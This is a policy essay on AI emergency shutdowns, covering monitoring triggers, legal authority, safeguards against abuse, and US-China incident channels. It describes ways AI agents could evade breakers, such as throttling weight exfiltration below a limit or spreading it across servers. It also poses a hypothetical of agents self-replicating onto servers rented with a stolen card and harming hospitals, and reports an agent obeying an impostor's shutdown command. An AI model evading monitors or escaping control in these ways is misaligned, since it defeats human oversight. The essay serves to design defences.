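### What trading halts and reactor trips measure

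The American stock market's circuit breaker halts trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The exchanges wrote these rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them. The market-wide breaker has triggered only five times, once in October 1997 under an older version and four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread.

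The 1997 halt is the clearest candidate for a false alarm. The limits were then set as fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index, and the market had risen so far that a fairly ordinary percentage fall reached the first one. Regulators later switched to percentages. A limit on AI agents could become outdated in the same way, because creating 500 new credentials in a day might be alarming at a company one year and routine the next.

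China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, partly because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators then suspended it. People and AI agents may change their behaviour if they know about a limit.

A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system measures physical quantities such as the rate of the reaction and the pressure, temperature and flow of the coolant. Engineers calculate safe limits for each plant, and the regulator approves them. If a reading crosses its limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year, often because of faults elsewhere in the plant that didn't threaten the core. The average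 is now less than one unexpected shutdown a year because operators have fixed many of the causes.

Many reactors have four sensors for each important quantity and shut down when at least two of them signal an emergency. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm on one day in 100 and catches 95% of real emergencies. A single sensor would cause a needless shutdown about every 100 days. With the two-out-of-four rule, needless shutdowns would happen about once in four and a half years, and the system would catch more than 99.9% of real emergencies. The rule adds almost no delay. These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently.

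### What could an AI circuit breaker measure?

An AI breaker needs a quantity that is closely linked to danger and sensors that the agents can't tamper with. Possible measurements include:

- the amount of data leaving a machine that stores model weights
- running copies that don't appear in the developer's inventory
- administrator accounts that no person approved
- jobs that continue after a stop command

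A breaker that cuts the connection when a server sends too much data to an unfamiliar address would be useful even against an AI system that knew the limit. If the limit were five gigabytes an hour, a system that stayed just below it would need about 11 hours to send a 54-gigabyte model file, which would give people time to notice. The system could spread the transfer across several servers, so the limit should apply to the whole facility.

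Some dangerous behaviour doesn't cross any single limit. Perez describes agents that drift away from their task through a series of steps that each look reasonable. In one study, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. That is encouraging for preventing accidents, but a system hiding its intentions might be much harder to predict.

### The case for deciding in advance

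Automatic stops can't cover everything, so a government also has to decide who may act without asking permission. Railways solved a version of this problem. According to Perez, an 1898 rule book for London's Metropolitan Railway had train drivers, guards and even gatekeepers carry small explosive charges that they could place on the track to stop an approaching train. A driver who heard an explosion and received no further signal was to assume there was danger. Staff could therefore stop a train without a manager's approval, and trains also stopped when communication broke down.

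American safety law is less consistent. Perez notes that a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the secretary of labor has to ask a court to order it. But California's refinery rules, which followed a 2012 fire, let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI contingency plan could give its duty officer similar authority over one facility.

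People don't always use the authority they are given. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts train station, and for more than 20 minutes nobody who passed pressed the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Professionals hesitate too. Perez cites a finding that pilots abort only about 3% of the unstable landings they are required to abort. Drills may help officials act sooner, and an automatic stop avoids the hesitation.

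Authority to stop a system is also useless without the technical means to do it. Perez had two AI models independently classify about 1,400 publicly reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 relevant cases, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, incidents involving agents or physical machines mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of fraud, deepfakes and similar harms mostly lacked someone with clear authority. Few of the incidents involved agents, so this is only weak evidence about them.

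### What a wrong stop costs

False alarms become frequent when many sites have breakers. Under the two-out-of-four rule above, 1,000 data centres would have a combined four or so needless stops a week. Customers would probably put up with this if each stop cut off a rack of servers for 15 minutes, but operators would soon switch the breakers off if each one disconnected a region with hospitals in it.

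*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual argument for an off switch depends on people being able to interrupt an AI system without creating a greater hazard. That may not be possible when the system schedules operations or controls a water supply, so officials should decide in advance which connections to keep open and which services to shut down more slowly. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, similarly tells organisations to plan for suddenly losing their AI tools.

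Stopping a machine can cause a disaster if people don't understand what else depends on it. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train in Quebec and shut down its locomotive, following railway instructions. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the train later rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted because the tsunami knocked out the cooling they still needed.

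An attacker could also misuse the stop mechanism. Perez describes Triton, malware built to reprogram the controllers that would safely shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. In another case, a stranger changed their display name to that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop command should therefore require a cryptographic signature or a known person on site.

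Gruetzemacher wants breakers to disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails or someone tampers with it. This keeps a rogue AI from escaping by sabotaging the breaker, but it also lets a vandal cause an outage the same way. The rule seems right for a test environment for experimental agents. For a hospital's servers, it would be safer to disconnect only the AI system and keep the medical records available.

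### The fear of abuse

A government that can switch off AI systems can threaten companies it dislikes. R Street Institute notes that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, during the contract dispute that also led to the Pentagon's supply chain label. The June export order came while the company was fighting that label in court. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that personality clashes contributed to the export order, though officials blamed the company for not taking a recent executive order seriously.

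Competitors could misuse the power too. At least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Anthropic's model, according to Axios. They may have had good reasons, but a company could exaggerate the danger of a rival's model just after its successful launch. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before its release, then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

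None of this proves that the order was retaliation. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. But the government presented its evidence verbally, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the order was a response to an emergency or retaliation.

The history of internet shutdowns gives more reason to worry. Egypt's government cut off almost the whole country for about five days during the 2011 protests. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. An emergency measure can also become routine. Iraq and Syria have repeatedly cut internet access to stop pupils from cheating in exams.

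India's experience is especially relevant because the country has elections and independent courts. The government cut communications in Kashmir in August 2019, citing public safety. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. But officials kept issuing new temporary orders, and high-speed mobile internet didn't return across the region until February 2021.

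A power to close whole data centres is easier to abuse than a power to act against one named model. Closing a data centre could silence protesters much as an internet shutdown does, because the same building may host newspapers and messaging services. A law that allows officials to close a building should therefore require them to show that they can't isolate the AI system by itself.

Refusing to create a dedicated power wouldn't remove the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a statute, the US government will keep improvising with export controls and supply chain labels. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The blogger thezvi considers the June order foolish, but in *The Once And Future Fable #3* he still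 thinks the White House needs to be able to demand that a dangerous model go offline. Anthropic itself accepts such a power if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

### Which safeguards cost time?

Most of the common safeguards don't delay a stop, because they limit its reach or apply afterwards.

| Safeguard | Delay before the stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | None, if the facts are easy to observe | May exclude an emergency nobody foresaw |
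| Expiry date | None | Officials can renew the order |
| Review after the event | None | Some of the harm can't be undone |
| Two-person approval | Usually minutes | The second person may be unreachable |
| Report to the legislature | None | Secrecy or party loyalty may blunt it |
| Compensation | None | Officials may hesitate because of the cost |
| Notice and a hearing first | Hours to weeks | A resisting system can keep spreading |

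A narrow trigger protects companies only if people can check whether it has been met. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises shutdown proposals from California and Congress in November 2026 for leaving their triggers undefined. Engineers can determine whether a copy is running that its developer can't stop, but whether a catastrophe is "imminent" is open to argument. Officials could still use the earlier calculation of expected harm to decide how large a stop the evidence justifies.

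Expiry dates force officials to justify an order again if they want to extend it. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, an emergency order from the environmental regulator can last up to 60 days. Kashmir shows that an expiry date is weak if officials can renew the order themselves, so somebody else should approve any extension. The machines shouldn't reconnect automatically when an order lapses, because a contained system could then wait for the order to expire.

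Judges can review an order to stop an AI system after it is issued, but officials may be able to reissue an order that a court has blocked. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. Perez recounts that a judge blocked the ban because officials had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court found that this was not contempt. An AI law could require new evidence before officials repeat a blocked order. The proposed American AI Kill Switch Act would keep an order in force while a company asked for reconsideration.

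Requiring two officials to approve the decision causes little delay if the law names enough people who can approve it. If each official is reachable 90% of the time, a rule that requires two particular officials would work only 81% of the time. A rule that accepts any two of five would work more than 99.9% of the time, as long as one network failure couldn't cut off all five. If copies of the system double every six hours, waiting ten minutes for the second approval would increase their number by about 2%.

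Reporting to the legislature after a stop does not delay it and may discourage careless stops. The reports should include the evidence, with a secret annex if necessary, and go to opposition members as well.

Compensating data centre operators might save time, since they would be less afraid to obey a shutdown order. If the money came from the budget of the department that gave the order, officials would have a reason to choose the smallest shutdown that would work. But they might also wait too long because they wanted to protect their budget, so a central emergency fund would be safer for urgent cases. Others harmed by the shutdown should also be eligible, because a hospital that lost its systems may have suffered more than the operator.

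A government can't always provide the safeguards of notice and a hearing before it acts, because a runaway agent keeps spreading in the meantime. For cases of possible misuse, Maldonado prefers partial restrictions, such as limiting a model to vetted users.

A law could still protect companies in urgent cases by requiring more approval for longer stops. A breaker might isolate one facility's AI servers for 15 minutes, two duty officers might extend that to 24 hours, and a minister might extend it to seven days. Anything longer would need approval from a judge, who would have a week to hear both sides while the servers stayed disconnected.

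## How could governments act together when a system crosses borders?

No treaty requires a government to warn other countries that an AI system has escaped control. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Governments have decades of experience with similar warnings about nuclear accidents, epidemics and military crises, but they have often sent these warnings late, especially when the news was embarrassing.

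### An American model on Malaysian servers

Suppose an American company's AI agents have copied its model onto servers they rented in Malaysia with a stolen payment card. The copies are now disrupting hospitals in China. The company can recognise the model but can't access the servers. Malaysia can order the data centre to disconnect the servers but doesn't know the copies are there. The Chinese hospitals' logs of the attack show Malaysian addresses but may contain nothing that points to the company.

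For governments to respond quickly, Washington has to tell Malaysia which machines to disconnect and tell China that no government ordered the attack. International law provides only a general duty that might cover these warnings. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known about the mines and hadn't warned the ships. The court said that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Malaysia would arguably break this rule if it knew about the copies and did nothing, but it can't know until somebody tells it. The rule fits the United States less well, because the machines are abroad.

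Only Malaysia could lawfully order the data centre to act. Its government might refuse because the customer has paid its bills, or because it suspects that the United States wants to disable a building that Chinese companies also use.

China might suspect an attack too. Players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed, and Chinese officials would face the same choice if they found an American model in their hospitals' computers. An American denial would hardly help, because Washington would also deny a deliberate attack. A warning would be far more believable if it came before the damage and included useful information, such as the addresses of the Malaysian servers.

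### What older warning systems have achieved

The first three arrangements in this table have a defined trigger and a legal duty. The fourth depends on goodwill.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An accident that releases, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety | Notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then share information that could limit the harm |
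| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event that meets two of four criteria: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions | Notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| US-Soviet agreement on accidental nuclear war (1971) | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war | Notify the other side immediately and try to make the weapon harmless |
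| Networks of cyber response teams | Whatever a team thinks others should know | None in most networks |

The nuclear convention was a response to Chernobyl, and governments negotiated it within months. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Each member of the convention names a contact point available around the clock, and an AI agreement could copy this arrangement at little cost.

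The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a mixed record. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day the accident began. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The convention has no penalty for failing to report. Other governments at least knew from the monitoring stations that something had happened, but no country has instruments that would detect a foreign AI model copying itself.

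The health regulations have a better trigger because officials can apply it before they know the cause. The WHO can also act on reports from journalists or scientists and ask the government to verify them. It learned of COVID-19 this way when its China office noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health commission on December 31, 2019.

After a notification, the WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency on the advice of a committee of experts. The committee was divided over COVID-19 on January 22 and 23, 2020, and the declaration came on January 30. Confirmed cases rose that week from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because testing improved. A committee that takes a week to agree would be much too slow for an AI system that doubles its copies every few days. The declaration also doesn't compel anyone to act, because its recommendations aren't binding.

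Governments can also be penalized for reporting a problem. South Africa reported the Omicron variant quickly in November 2021, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a country reported an escaped AI model, others might block its cloud companies. An AI agreement could make countries less afraid to report if members promised to restrict only the affected machines where possible.

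The Moscow-Washington hotline opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but neither side had a duty to use it. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't misread the flights. The 1971 agreement added a duty to warn the other side. Its trigger is the best model for AI because it includes "unexplained" incidents, so neither side may wait until it has found the cause. The agreement also requires the country whose weapon is involved to try to make it harmless. The AI equivalent would be for the developer's government to make every effort to stop the model.

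A hotline is useful only if someone will answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. The line already existed, but China declined because it considered the political atmosphere wrong. A channel for AI emergencies might be less vulnerable to such refusals if it connected technicians instead of ministers.

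Cyber response teams in different countries routinely exchange warnings and technical evidence without waiting for diplomats. The first team started after a worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, and a global forum called FIRST now connects hundreds of them. In the Malaysian example, the quickest route might be a call from an American team to a Malaysian team it already knew. But these networks have few ways to make an unwilling member act, and politics can interrupt them. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Other teams might need those members' help in an AI emergency.

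### The planned line between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold new AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after meeting China's vice-premier that the talks would include an emergency hotline. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman wouldn't confirm this and told reporters to ask the department in charge (Yicai, 2026, *Have China and the US Agreed to Set Up an Emergency Hotline on AI Safety?*).

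China and the US announced a channel for AI incidents two days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on detail.

A mistake by an AI system may have made the subject more urgent. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (2026), retells a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the spring. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and stopped them. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode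 to the channel. The system was under control throughout, but the episode shows how an AI error could look like a hostile act to the other side.

On November 10, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

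Governments would find it hard to agree on a threshold for alerts. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the system under discussion in September was for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Huxiu commentary raises the question of who would decide that a threat was serious enough. If each government judged for itself, Washington might regard copies on Malaysian servers as a commercial security problem and report them only after Chinese hospitals had failed. An observable trigger, such as a developer being unable to stop a running copy, would leave less to each government's judgment.

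After Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by a military system. It wouldn't help with the model in Malaysia, because nobody ordered that model to attack.

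*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the United States and China should build their relationship early. Operators of the Moscow-Washington hotline sent test messages every hour. American and Chinese duty officers could follow this practical example by sending each other a practice alert every week, with a made-up model and location. They would soon find out whether both sides understood the word "copy" in the same way.

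### China's warning in November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually blunt essay on AI. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the passage on its website on November 27.

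Qing Yuan writes that no single country's safety controls and emergency measures are sufficient. The essay describes incidents in 2026 in which one flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries. Governments had different thresholds for reporting the flaw and rules on disclosing it, which delayed efforts to limit the damage. Qing Yuan doesn't name the incidents, so outsiders can't check how much harm the delay caused.

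According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Jacquesthibs adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It fits earlier official documents. China's AI safety framework has called since 2025 for more agreement on tackling loss of control together, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, and the country's national emergency plan already covers AI.

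Despite its warning, the essay cautiously recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and building trust from there. That could take years. Sharing a list of telephone numbers for AI emergencies is hardly more sensitive than cooperating on disaster relief, so the two governments could reasonably begin with both.

### What other countries have agreed

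In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists who meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety made the most detailed proposal for international emergency planning. They called for emergency preparedness agreements between governments. National AI safety authorities would register advanced models, report incidents to each other, and agree on contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that require action. An international body would bring these authorities together. The signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, whom Zhang and colleagues describe as influential in Beijing. No government has signed such an agreement.

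An international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024. Its original members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have tested models together and compared methods, which would help them identify an escaped model. But the network is poorly placed to run a joint response because it deals with measurement and has no duty officers or authority over data centres. In the example, neither Malaysia nor China would be represented.

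In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies for all member states, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither could coordinate a shutdown. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Qing Yuan presents it as a response to requests from developing countries.

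A more useful UN project for emergencies is its directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents, which opened in 2024. The UN regularly checks whether these contacts respond. Governments could add an AI contact to each entry without negotiating a treaty.

### A few states or all of them?

Supporters of a small arrangement want the main host states for advanced computing to make a deal first. The United States and China alone host most of the world's capacity. A handful of governments can agree faster, keep secrets better and practise together. These governments also have the most power over the companies and machines involved, whereas a universal body would spend much of its time negotiating with states that couldn't stop a large model.

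China officially favours working through the United Nations. Xinhua's *China to Maintain Communication with the US through Intergovernmental AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesman stressed the UN's central role and promised to keep talking to the United States. Qing Yuan accuses unnamed countries of forming "small circles" that bypass the UN and ignore developing countries. Critics can also argue that a small club is unfair, because most of the world would be exposed to systems it had no part in building. Qing Yuan's essay cites World Bank figures showing that 87% of large AI models are in a few developed countries. Excluded governments also have less reason to cooperate when the club needs their help.

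China supports a universal body for writing rules and has also agreed to a two-country line for emergencies. This suggests that the choice between universal and smaller arrangements is less stark than its rhetoric implies.

How well joint action works depends largely on the size of the model. A model that needs a data centre full of specialised chips can run in relatively few countries, so an agreement among the main host countries might stop most copies. But a small model can run on household devices anywhere, so copies in countries outside the agreement could soon replace those that members removed.

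A small group should therefore handle drills and sensitive evidence, since it can start within months, but every country should have a way to send and receive warnings. The group also needs to include countries like Malaysia that rent out many servers but don't develop leading models. Otherwise, it would leave out the only government with legal authority over the machines in the example.

### Sharing a warning without sharing the model

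Governments have good reasons to keep quiet about an escaped model. A government that warns others admits that security failed and may reveal what the model can do. It also risks letting other governments obtain the model. If the United States gave Malaysia and China the server addresses, either could copy the weights before shutting the servers down. To prevent that, American officials might delay the warning, even if the delay harmed the Chinese hospitals.

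Some information is safer to share. The digital fingerprint of the model file would let other countries search for exact copies without learning how the model works. Addresses, stolen account details and descriptions of the attack method would also help defenders without revealing the weights. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, but warned that distrust could slow even these.

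The host country could preserve evidence by having technicians encrypt a copy of the affected disks and split the key between two governments, so that neither could decrypt the copy alone. Both governments would have to trust the technicians, who could make an unencrypted copy first.

China would also want proof that the danger was over. Malaysia could share records of the network traffic leaving the building or invite inspectors from a neutral country. Suppose the building has 2,000 racks of servers and copies remain on 20 of them. Inspectors who checked 100 racks at random would miss all 20 about 36% of the time, and checking 300 would reduce that to about 4%. But if only one rack held a copy, inspectors who checked 300 would still miss it 85% of the time. Random checks therefore can't prove that every copy is gone, although they can catch a government that hasn't really tried to clean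 up.

Inspections of this kind would be much harder inside a military network, where they might expose unrelated secrets. The 1986 nuclear convention avoided that problem by making reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI agreement with the same exemption would be easier to sign but would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

### Acting without the host's consent

If Malaysia refused to help, the United States or China might be tempted to disable the servers remotely. Police and other officials normally can't enforce their own laws on another state's territory without permission. Governments disagree about how this applies to computers, so an operation that one government considers lawful could look like a hostile act to another. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said there was no specific rule of sovereignty that banned cyber operations below the level of unlawful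 intervention. France took a much stricter view in 2019, treating unauthorised intrusions into its systems by another state as potential violations of its sovereignty.

A state that broke the rule might plead necessity. International law allows this defence only if the state had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if its action didn't seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the danger can't use the defence. China could plausibly plead necessity to save its hospitals, if disabling the servers didn't also shut down Malaysian hospitals. The United States would find it harder to use this defence if it had failed to supervise the company whose model escaped.

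The best-known example of necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. Salvage failed, and after ten days Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested. Two years later governments agreed on a convention that lets coastal states act against such ships on the high seas. They must normally consult the ship's home country first but can skip this in extreme urgency. Their measures must be proportionate, and they owe compensation for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

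An AI agreement could borrow those conditions, but it would have to go further because data centres, unlike ships on the high seas, are on a country's territory. Few governments would let foreigners switch off their computers, and a mistaken remote operation could damage a hospital or be taken for an act of war. The more drastic global measures, such as disrupting the whole internet, would affect dozens of countries that had no say.

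Governments would probably find it easier to promise to act themselves than to let another government act inside their borders. Malaysia, for example, could agree in advance to isolate a machine within two hours of receiving a fingerprint match and a signed request from another member of the agreement, and to reconnect it if the evidence proved wrong. The requesting country could pay for any damage from a false alarm. French police took a similar approach to removing the PlugX spying tool. They offered other governments the means to delete it and let each decide whether to do so at home. If a system spread in hours, each government would need to decide before the request arrived.
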